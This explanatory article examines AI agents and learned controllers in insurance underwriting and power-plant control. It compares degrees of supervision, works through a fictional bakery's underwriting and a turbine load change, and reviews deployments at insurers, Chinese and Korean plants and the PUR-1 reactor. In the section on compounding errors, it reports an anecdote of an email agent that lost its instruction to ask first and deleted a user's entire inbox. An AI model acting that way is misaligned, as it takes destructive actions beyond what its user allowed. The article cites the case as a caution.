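# AI agents in unattended insurance underwriting and power plant control

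## What it means for an AI agent to work unattended

Insurers and power companies have begun to give AI systems work that people used to do themselves or watch continuously. In insurance, this work is underwriting, or deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. In a power plant, it is control, or keeping temperatures, pressures and output where they should be as demand, weather and fuel change. Much of the public evidence about both comes from simulations or from companies describing their own systems.

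Suppose a bakery owner applies for business insurance at eleven at night. Software reads the form and the attached accounts, looks up the address and claims history, finds that the bakery falls within what the insurer allows it to accept, sets a premium and issues the policy, all without any employee of the insurer seeing the file. Insurers call it straight-through processing when a case goes from application to outcome without a person handling it. Issuing the policy is an act of binding, which commits the insurer to cover the risk. Insurers already advertise parts of this process. In Insurance Age's *Cowbell co-founder*, Cowbell, a cyber and specialty insurer, claims that AI agents working with human underwriters now produce eligible specialty quotes in minutes instead of days or weeks, though a quote is not yet a bound policy.

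Ansaldo Energia, a turbine maker, sells a system for power plants called AutoTune that continuously monitors a gas turbine's combustion, fuel composition and exhaust emissions, as well as ambient conditions. It then adjusts the turbine's controller, varying the flow of pilot gas, reducing load and shifting the target exhaust temperature (the setpoint). So if the fuel changes overnight, the turbine's output can drop without an operator doing anything. NS Energy's *Modernising 4000F and V94.3A Fleets for Renewables-Driven Flexibility*, which gives the maker's account, reports more than 50 AutoTune installations.

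AutoTune is used in closed loop, meaning that its output changes the process directly. In advisory use, the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out. In July, Emerson (2026), a supplier of plant control systems, announced five advisory agents. When a steam turbine's start-up stalls, one of them identifies the cause and suggests a correction, and the operator decides what to do. In both kinds of use, the plant also has a separate safety system that can shut it down or hold it in a safe state regardless of what the normal controller does.

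An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools or connected systems. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar definition. An agent works unattended when no person approves each action or watches continuously, though someone may be on call or check afterwards. A plant under closed-loop control is not necessarily unattended, since an operator may be watching the screen the whole time.

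### Rules, learned controllers and language-model agents

News reports often use the word "agent" for quite different technologies. ECNS's *China Energy deploys 100+ AI agents across industrial chain, boosting productivity* (2026) is an example. An executive of China Energy, a state-owned group, told a press conference that the group's own large language model powers more than 100 agents, 41 of them in power generation. The results he listed were a 6.7% productivity gain at a fully automated coal mine, round-the-clock running of driverless haul trucks, and a 91.8% cut in daily manual tasks at a coal-fired power plant. A language model might have helped cut the manual tasks but is much less likely to be steering the trucks, and the report does not specify which technology produced which result.

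The distinction matters most when something turns up that the designers did not foresee.

Fixed rules and scripted sequences do what somebody wrote down in advance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 calls this automation and gives the example of a reactor protection system, which acts when a process parameter crosses a defined limit. An insurer's equivalent might be a rule that accepts any bakery below a certain turnover with no claims in five years. Such rules and sequences behave predictably in unforeseen cases, but the result may be bad. If a case fails a condition, the sequence stops and waits for a person. According to Emerson, finding out why a turbine start-up has stalled can take hours of manual work. If a case meets every condition, it goes through. The insurer's rule would accept a bakery that keeps fireworks in the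 back room but otherwise qualifies, because nobody thought to exclude fireworks.

Learned controllers get their behaviour from data, or from trial and error in a simulator, and each one serves a single process. Under the NRC's test, a controller counts as learned if training determines both when it acts and what it does. Yokogawa, a control-systems company, and the oil company Aramco have put several such controllers into closed-loop use at a gas-processing plant in Saudi Arabia (not a power plant, though the control problem is similar). Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes how engineers built a detailed simulator of the unit that removes acid gas and trained the controllers in it against many disturbances. They then introduced the controllers one subsection at a time and connected them to the existing control system, leaving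 its safety and interlock functions intact. The companies report early reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% in power use.

According to the same account, these controllers can adapt to scenarios that their training did not explicitly include. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, is more cautious. It warns that a model may lose accuracy when it receives data unlike its training data or when the production process is altered. These claims can both be true. A controller trained on many hot days will probably manage a slightly hotter one, but a replacement valve that opens at a different speed changes the process it learned. The controller produces an output in either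 situation, and unless engineers have added a separate check, nothing marks the second output as less trustworthy. The controller also can't read the maintenance note about the valve, because it receives only the signals wired to it.

An agent built on a language model could read the note. Without a rule written for the case, it could also read a covering letter that mentions fireworks, connect the fireworks with the ovens, and write back to ask how much powder is on the premises. Papers from an August 2026 meeting at the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, distinguish such "agentic" systems from software that only generates text. They describe an agentic system as one that can work through a series of steps, look things up, update other systems, and affect a process directly instead of supporting a human decision.

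CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, so the same input can produce different answers. The model can also produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, says in the trade magazine POWER that getting a slightly different answer each time may be fine when drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant.

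Errors also accumulate over long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, said in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 of them. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing all 20 steps without an error is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This figure shows how errors compound but is not a forecast for any insurer's system, because Anadkat expected agents to improve and real errors are neither independent nor all fatal.

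Goldman also recounts that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting. For weeks it worked properly in a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted everything while she ran to the computer to stop it. This is one person's anecdote about email, but it shows the weakness of a limit that exists only as text the agent has to keep in its working memory. A plant interlock does not have this weakness.

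The two industries tend to use different kinds of AI. CISA and its partners write that in industrial companies, predictive models typically sit in the operational layers close to the equipment, and language models in the business layers above, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Underwriting consists largely of documents, which suits language models. The definition of an agent given earlier covers both learned controllers and language-model agents, but it excludes fixed rules, even when they run unattended.

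### Degrees of supervision

For decades, researchers have graded automation by how much of the work humans do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely to the levels now used for self-driving cars. Four degrees are enough for underwriting and plant control. The examples are illustrative.

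| Degree of supervision | Underwriting | Plant control |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The agent drafts an acceptance and an underwriter signs it | The agent proposes a setpoint and an operator enters it |
| A person watches and can intervene | An underwriter follows the queue and can stop a policy before it goes out | The agent moves the setpoint while an operator watches and can take over |
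| A person reviews afterwards | The agent binds overnight and an underwriter checks a sample the next week | The agent runs the unit overnight and an engineer reads the log in the morning |
| Nobody reviews | The agent binds, and no one opens the file unless a claim arrives | The agent adjusts the process, and no one reads the log unless something fails |

Unattended operation means the last two rows of the table, which published scales tend not to distinguish. At the first of the NRC's levels, a person decides with help from a machine; at the second, the machine makes recommendations that a person vets and carries out. At the third, the machine operates under human oversight, and at the last it is fully autonomous and relies on neither intervention nor oversight. Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The observer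 can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Neither scale distinguishes a log that an engineer reads every morning from one that nobody opens, although an engineer who reads the log could catch a nightly error after one night, while an unread log could let it continue for a year.

The approver level resembles what many insurers would want. The agent works alone and turns to a person only when it cannot proceed or when an action is consequential enough to need a signature. In the bakery example, the insurer would let the agent accept small risks and hold large ones for a person to approve. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and that a person who sees only occasional requests may start approving them without much thought, a form of automation bias.

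They also distinguish capability from autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. A very capable agent may have instructions to ask before every step, while a simple one that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised. Leaving a system unattended therefore reflects a company's choices and is little evidence of how good the system is. Calling a system an "agent" also does not imply that people are no longer involved. Most AI agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

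A single system can also fall into several rows of the table. Vertafore (2026), a maker of insurance software, launched an agent in July that reads emailed applications without needing approval, extracts the key facts, checks for missing information and generates follow-up requests. It then passes the organised file to an underwriter, who evaluates the risk and decides whether to insure. Vertafore reports 87% accuracy from early users but doesn't say what counts as accurate. If the figure refers to extracted facts, the underwriter is deciding on a file that contains some errors. Emerson's plant agents similarly monitor equipment in the background without being prompted, but leave every change to the operator.

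US insurance regulators have already asked about supervision separately for each use of a model. The NAIC's December 2022 survey of car insurers tabulates the level of decision-making for each use of an underwriting model. Its 2023 survey of home insurers found differences even within fraud detection, where most models that refer claims for investigation augmented human decisions, while the other models were, in the NAIC's terms, a mixture of augmentation and support. It therefore means little to call an insurer's underwriting or a plant's control "autonomous" without specifying the action.

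### How the two jobs differ

Underwriting and plant control place different demands on any supervisor. Some published work supports this for plant control, while the claim about underwriting is inferred mainly from how insurance policies work.

Harm in a plant can develop within minutes. Ansaldo Energia advertises that, with AutoTune and a related upgrade, a turbine can change its output by up to 50 MW per minute. A turbine moving at that rate in the wrong direction would be 250 MW off after five minutes. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. A person on call at home is of little use in that time, so the safety system has to respond. Harm to an insurer usually takes longer. If an agent underwrites a bakery badly, the insurer has taken on a risk at the wrong price, but it loses nothing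 immediately and pays only if the bakery has a fire. Harm to the applicant can come sooner, for instance when an agent wrongly refuses a business that cannot open without cover.

Reversing an action does not always reverse its effects. An operator can move a setpoint back with one command, but the command does not repair a part that has already overheated. Koch, writing in POWER, gives the example of restarting an offshore oil field, where one misstep in the sequence can lead to the loss of as much as a week of production. An insurer can correct a price at renewal, and can sometimes cancel or amend a policy earlier if the contract and the law allow it, but it generally has to pay once the insured loss has happened. If an insurer wrongfully refuses to cover a business that then burns down, correcting the decision afterward does not get the business a payout.

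Errors also usually surface sooner in plant control than in underwriting. A plant has sensors on most things that matter, and a serious control error tends to set off an alarm or a shutdown. Errors that do gradual harm, such as a setpoint that wastes a little fuel or wears out a part early, are harder to see. In underwriting, nearly all errors are slow to surface. A wrongly accepted risk looks like any other policy until a claim comes in, possibly years later, and most policies never produce one. A wrongly refused applicant leaves no claims record with the insurer, so the error may never show up in the insurer's results.

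That delay makes repetition dangerous. A fault in a controller mostly affects the one physical process it controls, although a flaw in a product with 50 installations could appear at many sites at once. An underwriting agent applies the same reading of the same form to every applicant. If an insurer binds 200 policies a night with an agent that misreads one form in fifty, it will have 120 wrongly assessed policies after thirty nights, quite possibly before the first claim. An underwriter who opens a few files at random may well pick none of them.

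## How an AI agent underwrites an insurance application

In this example, the bakery owner's broker emails the insurer a submission, which consists of an application form, last year's accounts and a list of past claims. The table shows the steps from submission to policy. The bakery and its figures are fictional, and insurers divide the work in different ways. An insurer's appetite is the range of business it wants. A limit is the most it will pay, and a deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays.

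| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What usually does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the submission | The email and attachments | Documents sorted into form, accounts and claims list | Language model |
| Extracting facts | The sorted documents | Turnover $600,000, nine staff, two gas ovens, one small claim | Language model |
| Querying outside data | Business name and address | Building age, flood zone, sanctions result | Fixed look-ups, which an agent may select |
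| Classifying the business | The facts so far | An industry code for a retail bakery | Language model or predictive model |
| Testing appetite and guidelines | The code and the facts | Accept, decline or refer to an underwriter | Fixed rules, sometimes with a language model |
| Asking for missing facts | Gaps and contradictions | An email asking when an electrician last replaced the wiring | Language model |
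| Pricing | The completed facts | A premium of $1,500 before any deductible | Pricing model |
| Setting limits and deductibles | The cover requested and the price | A $1 million liability limit, a $1,000 deductible and a premium of about $1,458 | Fixed rules and the pricing model |
| Binding | The broker's acceptance of the quote | A policy in force | Fixed rule or underwriter |

Language models handle most of the early work, when information arrives in inconsistent formats. One broker may state a company's turnover in the body of an email, while another attaches a scanned balance sheet. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes insurers testing agents that extract facts from such attachments, compare them with outside data and flag anything odd or missing before an underwriter decides.

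An agent differs most from a script in its look-ups. A script sends the same queries for every bakery, but an agent that finds a second address in the accounts can look that up too, and may find a warehouse that the form leaves out. The useful queries depend on the trade. For ships, *Marine underwriting*, a proposal from the consultancy Thoughtworks, has the software pull the vessel's history, complete the sanctions checks and find comparable quotes before the underwriter opens the file.

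Much of the price depends on how the business is classified. If the form lists a bakery but the accounts show that most of its income comes from three supermarkets, the business is closer to a food manufacturer, and the insurer may charge a different liability rate or decline the application. A rule that checks only the trade field would miss this. A language model could catch it, but could also misclassify an ordinary bakery that sells a few cakes to a café.

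Some guidelines, such as "No wiring older than 30 years", are tests that ordinary code can apply exactly. Others, such as "Take care where heat sources are close to flammable storage", need interpretation, so the insurer has to use a language model or send the case to a person. Commercial Express, a British managing general agent (a firm that underwrites on insurers' behalf), has opened part of this step to brokers. Its assistant, Jamie, answers their questions about appetite, eligibility and exclusions at any hour, according to Insurance Age's *Commercial Express claims first to market with 24/7 virtual underwriting assistant ‘Jamie’*. These answers don't put any cover in place.

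Duck Creek, an insurance software company, combines generative AI with fixed rules in its agent platform. IDM's *Duck Creek AI platform targets underwriting and claims* reports the company's argument that insurers need both because their decisions must satisfy regulators and be fully explainable. The argument also helps sell its product, but it is sound. Code that checks the age of a building's wiring gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can see which condition failed.

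The price normally comes from a statistical model that actuaries fit to past claims. Suppose it gives the bakery a 0.5% chance of a fire in the coming year, at an average cost of $120,000, and a 2% chance of a liability claim, at an average cost of $15,000. The expected cost is 0.005 × $120,000 + 0.02 × $15,000 = $900. If commission, expenses and profit take 40% of the premium, the insurer has to charge $900 / 0.6 = $1,500. Assuming every claim is larger than $1,000, a $1,000 deductible lowers the expected cost by 0.025 × $1,000 = $25, and so lowers the premium by $25 / 0.6, or about $42.

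The language model supplied the inputs for this calculation but did not perform it. If it had misread the turnover as $60,000, the pricing model would have calculated correctly, but the premium would have been for a much smaller bakery.

Binding is technically the simplest step, since it can take a single instruction to the insurer's policy system. Deciding who or what may give that instruction is harder. In July, hyperexponential (2026), which makes pricing software for commercial insurers, launched an agent with several modes. In one, the agent moves a case forward wherever the insurer's rules, confidence thresholds and authority limits allow, and in another it pauses for an underwriter. The company describes the end point as a "fully priced and quoted risk", which is the step before binding. The assistant from Convr (2026), another supplier, can finalise a submission, but only after an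 underwriter prompts it.

### Straight-through underwriting before language models

Insurers automated this whole sequence for simple policies long before language models, mainly by excluding information that didn't fit a fixed format. On a car insurance form, nearly every answer is a number or a choice from a list. Rules screen out the drivers the insurer does not want, a statistical model sets prices for the rest, and the customer buys the policy online. By the 1990s, life insurers had rule engines that used answers to health questions to accept applicants, raise their premiums or refer them to an underwriter. Many insurers later added predictive models that use prescription and driving records, so that some applicants could skip the blood test. A person still reviewed applications when the applicant's history did not fit the questions.

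IndiaFirst Life, an Indian life insurer, cut the time it takes to issue a policy by 58% after adopting this older kind of automated underwriting and simplifying its sales processes, according to a case study by its software supplier Salesforce that Mint cites. Mint warns against crediting AI agents with the improvement. Salesforce did not announce that the insurer had selected its Agentforce agents for new-business underwriting until 27 August 2026. The insurer's plans include using agents to review customers' documents and flag discrepancies. Sankaranarayanan Raghavan, its technology chief, says it will keep human oversight and is introducing agents where volumes are high and it can reverse the decisions.

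Insurers have also automated some underwriting of large commercial risks. At Lloyd's of London, several insurers often share one risk. A lead underwriter negotiates the price and terms, and other insurers follow by taking a percentage. Ki, a Lloyd's syndicate that began underwriting in 2021, uses an algorithm to quote for these follow shares. Such an algorithm can commit an insurer to a complicated risk that none of its own underwriters has studied, but it depends on a lead underwriter elsewhere having studied it.

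### What insurers have put into use

Hiscox, a specialist insurer, set out to automate part of the lead's job. In December 2023, it and Google Cloud presented a model that extracted data from emailed submissions and automated the path to a quote, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. The live version began with renewals of sabotage and terrorism cover in the US and Canada, excluding the New York and Chicago areas, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Update* (2024). Google's Gemini language model assesses each risk, and the system prepares an email to the broker with the price filled in, which an underwriter then reviews. Renewals are a cautious place to start because the insurer already knows the customer, and excluding two big cities probably limits how much terrorism exposure can build up in one place.

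Paul Cooper, Hiscox's finance chief, said about two-thirds of the company's sabotage and terrorism business now goes through this process, according to Reinsurance News. He also wants to use parts of it in other lines of business.

AIG, a large American insurer, has a generative AI tool, AIG Assist, that supports underwriters at Lexington, its subsidiary for risks outside the standard market. *AI advancing faster than expected as AIG builds multi-agentic solution* (Musselwhite, 2026) reports what Peter Zaffino, then AIG's chief executive, told investors about Lexington's property insurance for mid-sized businesses. He said the tool had helped underwriters quote 30% more submissions, cut their time to quote by 55% and increased binding by about 40%. AIG describes the size of the risks there only as "middle market", and public accounts of such systems rarely include a sum insured.

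AIG has also begun testing teams of agents. In Zaffino's example, one agent would extract data from the submission, another would check the risk against AIG's guidelines, a third would compare the price with portfolio targets, and a fourth would combine their output. He said that the agents would supplement underwriters' analysis, that AIG could monitor each one and intervene in real time, and that human oversight would remain essential. He added that agents could work alone for less than an hour when AIG started with Claude 2.0, an early language model from Anthropic, and can now do so for up to 30 hours. Running time matters little for a file that takes minutes, and it does not show whether the decisions are good.

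Another AIG project comes closer to unattended acceptance. AIG and the broker McGill and Partners announced a partnership under which AIG expects to take 25% of up to $1.6 billion of premium that McGill places for specialty clients, so AIG's share could reach $400 million. AIG analysed the broker's portfolio and wrote criteria for underwriting in real time on McGill's trading platform. The companies say they will use agentic AI to manage how AIG deploys its capacity (the amount of cover it is willing to provide) and how the portfolio performs. It seems that preset criteria determine which risks AIG shares in, and that the agents monitor the total. In this market one insurer leads and others follow, so an underwriter at another insurer may well have negotiated the terms. The companies did not specify whether anyone at AIG approves each risk.

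The Allianz system that PYMNTS describes instead analyses damage documents and prioritises claims after storms. Suppliers tend to make broader claims than insurers do. CoverGo (2026) says that leading insurers and brokers already use its agents to process documents, answer questions and generate quotes, but does not say which insurers use which agent. None of the three agents binds a policy.

### Speed, volume and consistency

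Speed is the best-supported benefit. Cooper says that Hiscox cut its turnaround from about three days to about three minutes. According to the 2023 announcement, manual extraction typically took up to three days, and much of that was presumably time spent waiting in a queue. The comparison shows how much sooner a broker gets an answer, which matters commercially, but it probably overstates the labour saved. AIG's 55% figure is far smaller, perhaps because its underwriters still do more of the work.

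Several other figures are illustrations or have no clear basis. Arun Kumar Parameswaran, who runs Salesforce in South Asia, said that a four-hour underwriting process could take less than 30 seconds, which Mint labels an illustration. hyperexponential's agent priced a cyber risk in under three minutes, but this was in a live demonstration at the company's own event. Thoughtworks calculates that administration takes a team of 15 marine underwriters 9,000 hours a year, which is 600 hours each, or 40% of a 1,500-hour year. That figure doesn't show how much of the work software would remove. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), an opinion article, reports that insurers using advanced AI achieve up to 99% accuracy in risk assessments, but it identifies neither the insurers nor the test. It is unclear how such accuracy could be tested, since a risk that never produces a claim may still have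 been underpriced.

The evidence on volume comes mostly from AIG. The company aimed to reach 500,000 submissions a year at Lexington by 2030 and had already passed 370,000, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG's Zaffino* (2026). Zaffino said that AIG was processing the larger volume without additional staff. This could benefit customers as well as AIG, because a broker whose submission goes unanswered gets no quote.

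The tool's contribution to the extra business is less clear. If the 30% and 40% increases both refer to numbers of submissions, the share of quotes that turned into policies rose by only about 8% (1.40 / 1.30 = 1.077), so most of the growth came from quoting more. Market conditions may also have helped. MarketBeat's *American International Group Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), an automated summary of the same call, reports that Zaffino called this part of Lexington one of the fastest-growing segments in property and that AIG's property prices in North America fell by 11%. Customers accept cheaper quotes more readily, regardless of the software used. AIG reported no comparison with similar underwriters who lacked the tool, and it will take years of claims to show whether the additional policies were worth writing.

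*AIG Executive Chair and Former CEO Zaffino Set to Exit for Palantir* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Zaffino was due to leave AIG's board on 15 September for Palantir. Palantir supplies the platform on which AIG is building its agents. The move is another reason to want his earlier figures confirmed by someone else, though it does not make them wrong.

Consistency has the weakest evidence. Zaffino promised "inherent consistency" from AIG's agents. Two underwriters may well price the same bakery differently, and PYMNTS suggests that standard data extraction could reduce such variation. But Parameswaran, who sells agents, acknowledges that a language model's answers can vary, so the consistency comes mainly from the fixed rules and the pricing model. An insurer could easily check this by running one submission twenty times and comparing the quotes, but none of the companies discussed here seems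 to have published such a test.

### Binding complex risks without approval

As of early October 2026, no insurer appears to have publicly confirmed that a language-model agent binds complex commercial risks without a person approving each one. AIG's arrangement with McGill could allow unattended acceptance, but the companies have not said that an agent makes that decision.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence on its own, because an insurer could switch on a straight-through mode for part of its business without telling anyone. But suppliers would have good reason to advertise such a customer, and none of those discussed here seems to have done so. In July, hyperexponential itself wrote that few insurers had moved AI into live underwriting. Franklin Manchester, an adviser at the analytics company SAS, predicted in *How agentic AI is rewiring insurance for 2026* (Morgan, 2025) that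 the uses to mature by the end of 2026 would be ones with little downside, and that for the foreseeable future agents would not make complete determinations without human oversight. His example was claims, but the public record on underwriting fits his forecast so far.

Unattended binding is more likely to begin with small risks like the bakery. An insurer that already binds such policies from an online form could start accepting emails too, and have a language model fill in the form from them. The rules, pricing model and authority limits would stay the same, and nobody would have to decide to let a language model bind anything. But each policy would depend on facts that a language model had extracted and no person had checked.

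## How AI systems control a power plant

A power plant keeps its temperatures, pressures and output steady with control loops, and most of these contain no AI. In each loop, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with its target value and calculates a correction, and a motor moves a valve or rod. Then the sensor measures again, often within a second.

Suppose a gas turbine should be producing 200 MW but the meter reads 197. Most industrial loops turn that 3 MW error into a valve movement with a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative:

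correction = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here e is the error, and Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that engineers choose for each loop. If Kp is 0.2 percentage points of valve opening per megawatt, the first term opens the fuel valve by 0.6 points for a 3 MW error. The second term grows for as long as the error lasts. If Ki is 0.05 points per megawatt of error per second, a 3 MW error that lasts four seconds adds another 0.6 points. This term removes the small error that the first term alone would leave. The third term eases the valve back when output is rising fast, to limit overshoot.

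In a nuclear reactor, the equivalent loop measures neutrons and moves a control rod. Pushing the rod further in makes it absorb more neutrons, which lowers the power.

### From the grid to the valve

A control loop holds a setpoint that comes from the layers above it. Those layers also run start-ups and determine how much electricity the plant produces. Different plants divide the layers differently. The last column of the table lists possibilities rather than common practice.

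| Layer | What it decides | Typical pace | Usual method | Where AI could fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output schedule | How many megawatts to produce, and when | Seconds to a day ahead | Grid operator's instructions and market bids | A predictive model forecasts demand, or a language-model agent drafts bids |
| Sequences | The order of steps in a start-up or shutdown | Minutes to hours | Scripts | A language-model agent explains why a step has stalled |
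| Setpoints | The temperatures, pressures and flows to hold | Seconds to minutes | Fixed curves and optimisation software | A learned controller chooses the setpoints |
| Loops | How far to move each valve or rod | Seconds or less | PID | A learned controller calculates the movement |

The safety system is separate from all four layers and can override them.

A fictional plant has one gas turbine and one steam turbine, which runs on steam made with the gas turbine's exhaust heat. The plant is producing 300 MW, 200 from gas and 100 from steam, when the grid operator's computer sends a request for 350 MW.

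The plant's control system first turns the request into a climb of 10 MW a minute over five minutes. It raises the gas turbine's target towards 233 MW and leaves the remaining 117 MW to the steam turbine. Extra steam takes several minutes to arrive, so the gas turbine has to run somewhat above 233 MW at first. Meanwhile, the setpoint layer adjusts the target exhaust temperature, because burning more fuel could otherwise overheat the blades or push emissions over the limit. Separate loops then open the fuel valve, let more air into the compressor, and feed more water to the boiler.

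If another power station fails while the plant is increasing its output and the grid's frequency drops, the turbine's speed governor opens the fuel valve further within seconds, without a command from the control layers above it. If the plant were switched off, it would first need to go through a start-up sequence. Gas turbines can reach full load in about an hour, roughly five times faster than coal units, according to Xinhua's *China's first 550-megawatt F-class gas turbine unit starts power generation* (2026).

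This change of load requires no manual action and no AI. A learned controller might do the same job with less fuel, for instance by finding a better exhaust temperature for humid evenings. If yesterday's maintenance log includes a request to limit strain on a repaired bearing, a language-model agent could propose raising output by only 5 MW a minute. The change would then take ten minutes, and someone would have to tell the grid operator.

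### What a learned controller replaces

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of controlling the same rod on PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The digital twin is a set of computer models that are updated with live measurements from the reactor.

The simplest of the three controllers uses PID and responds to the gap between measured and target power. A second uses model predictive control. It predicts how power would respond to different rod movements over a short period, then picks the movements that would keep power closest to the target within limits on power, its rate of change and reactivity (a measure of how strongly the chain reaction is growing or dying away). A predictive controller typically makes only the first movement, then measures again and repeats the calculation. Engineers can build one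 without machine learning.

The third uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each movement it receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the controller to increase the total. A simple reward for holding power steady might be:

reward = −(power error)² − 0.5 × (rod movement)²

A controller that moves the rod by 1 cm and ends up 2% away from the target scores −4 − 0.5 = −4.5. One that leaves the rod alone and ends up 3% away scores −9. Over many thousands of trials, training favours the first response. The designer defines good control without specifying which movement to make in each situation.

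Model predictive control can reject any movement that its model predicts would break a limit. If a reinforcement learning designer expresses the same limit only as a penalty in the reward, the trained controller may still break it when the rest of the reward outweighs the penalty. Engineers can add a separate check that blocks movements that would break the limit.

Training also needs a fast simulator. A detailed simulation of neutrons in PUR-1 takes about 2 hours on a computing cluster, and one of heat and water flow takes 8.6 hours. Theos and colleagues therefore use surrogate models, which learn to approximate the results of the slow simulations. A controller trained on a surrogate can pick up the surrogate's errors.

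Learned controllers can also work at the supervisory level. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a reinforcement learning controller supervises a simplified model of a salt-cooled reactor concept. The controller sets the reactor's power output and manages pump maintenance, so it could in principle reduce output now to make a pump last longer.

Language models are poorly suited to the control loop itself. On PUR-1, measurement, calculation and command must together take less than one second, so a language model that needs several seconds to answer would miss several cycles. The Purdue team instead uses one to answer questions that operators ask in ordinary English, for example about the conditions for an interlock. The model searches the reactor's manuals, logs and live data. It returns an answer with source excerpts and a trace of its reasoning, and the operator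 decides what to do with them.

### Huaneng's gas turbines in Shanghai

In December 2025, China Huaneng Group, a state-owned power company, announced that a new system at its Shanghai gas power station could start the generating units, connect them to the grid, regulate their load and shut them down without human intervention. CGTN's *China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (2025) reports that the system also assesses the condition of equipment, anticipates changes and adjusts its control strategy in advance. Throughout the test run, the units met the requirements for all key operating parameters. Huaneng did not say how long the test lasted or what the requirements were.

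Scripts can do much of the work of starting and stopping a power plant. *国产超(超)临界火电机组智能控制系统的工程应用* (彭, 刘 and colleagues, 2016) covers automatic start-up and shutdown in Chinese coal units. The Xiaoshan gas plant in Zhejiang had good reason to automate, having started and stopped its units 1,180 times in four years. Each start used to require several staff to carry out more than a hundred operations and adjustments. In a profile of Wang Zhongde, the engineer who led the change, the journalist 羊 (Yang Rongjiang) describes the one-button sequence that replaced them. It runs from the first auxiliary pump to loading the generator, with few or no pauses for a person.

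ZDNet Korea's *한난, 국내 최초 ‘열병합발전소 완전 자동운전 시스템’ 구축 성공* reports that Korea District Heating Corporation has fully automated a 500 MW-class heat and power plant at Hwaseong. An operator enters the time at which the plant should connect to the grid and presses start. The system then prepares the auxiliary equipment, connects the turbines, adjusts their output and begins supplying heat. It also responds automatically to emergencies. The company says unplanned shutdowns have become less frequent but gives no figure. Its president described AI that learns and optimises operating conditions as a future step, so the current system runs the plant from start-up to shutdown without a learned controller.

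Most of Huaneng's start-up and shutdown is therefore probably scripted. Any learned components are more likely to be in the parts that assess equipment and anticipate changes, although model predictive control can also anticipate changes without learning. Huaneng has not published a technical account that would settle the question.

It is also unclear whether anyone was in the control room, since "without any human intervention" means only that nobody had to act. The news reports all seem to originate with the company. For instance, Pandaily's *China’s First Fully Autonomous Gas Turbine Power Generation Control System Goes Live* (2025) repeats Huaneng's announcement and cites the state broadcaster CCTV as its source.

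The commercial motive for automation is probably to save work in starting and stopping the plant. Power Technology lists what appears to be the same plant as a 1,170 MW station for periods of peak demand, with an output of 2,097,000 MWh. If that is one year's output, the plant produced about 20% of what it could have produced by running at full power all year (2,097,000 / (1,170 × 8,760) = 0.205). A plant that is idle so much of the time probably starts and stops often, so automating those steps saves more work than it would at a plant that runs continuously.

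### A learned controller on a research reactor

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a test in which a computer system remotely adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in Indiana. The system linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia. The researchers began with an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The task was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations, which is much easier than starting a reactor or following large swings in demand.

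PUR-1 is also tiny. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, it produces about enough power to run ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kW. A large commercial reactor produces about 3,000 MW of heat, 300,000 times as much. PUR-1 generates no electricity, and natural circulation of the water in its pool is enough to cool it.

The learned controller could not move the reactor's own three control rods. Theos and colleagues explain that measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. A motor on the rig moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil, which slightly changes the neutron population. The reactor's instruments register the change, but the rig cannot send commands to the reactor's controls. Chris Ritter, who leads AI work at the Idaho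 laboratory, said the reactor's own safety controls always took precedence in the experiment.

Controlling a reactor from another state adds delay. In separate tests at PUR-1, encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. That would leave about 610 milliseconds of the one second available to calculate a rod movement and return the command. If data goes missing on the way, software called a Kalman filter estimates the neutron population from the reactor's equations until measurements resume, and an automatic controller can use that estimate. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the equations, so it becomes less reliable the longer the gap lasts.

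The filter can also help detect faults and cyberattacks by raising an alarm when a measurement is too far from the prediction. The paper's example threshold has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each normal reading, or about 180 false alarms an hour at one reading a second. The paper suggests adding a margin to the threshold and looking at the rate of alarms over time, which helps to separate a lasting problem from a brief, harmless disturbance such as a change of setpoint.

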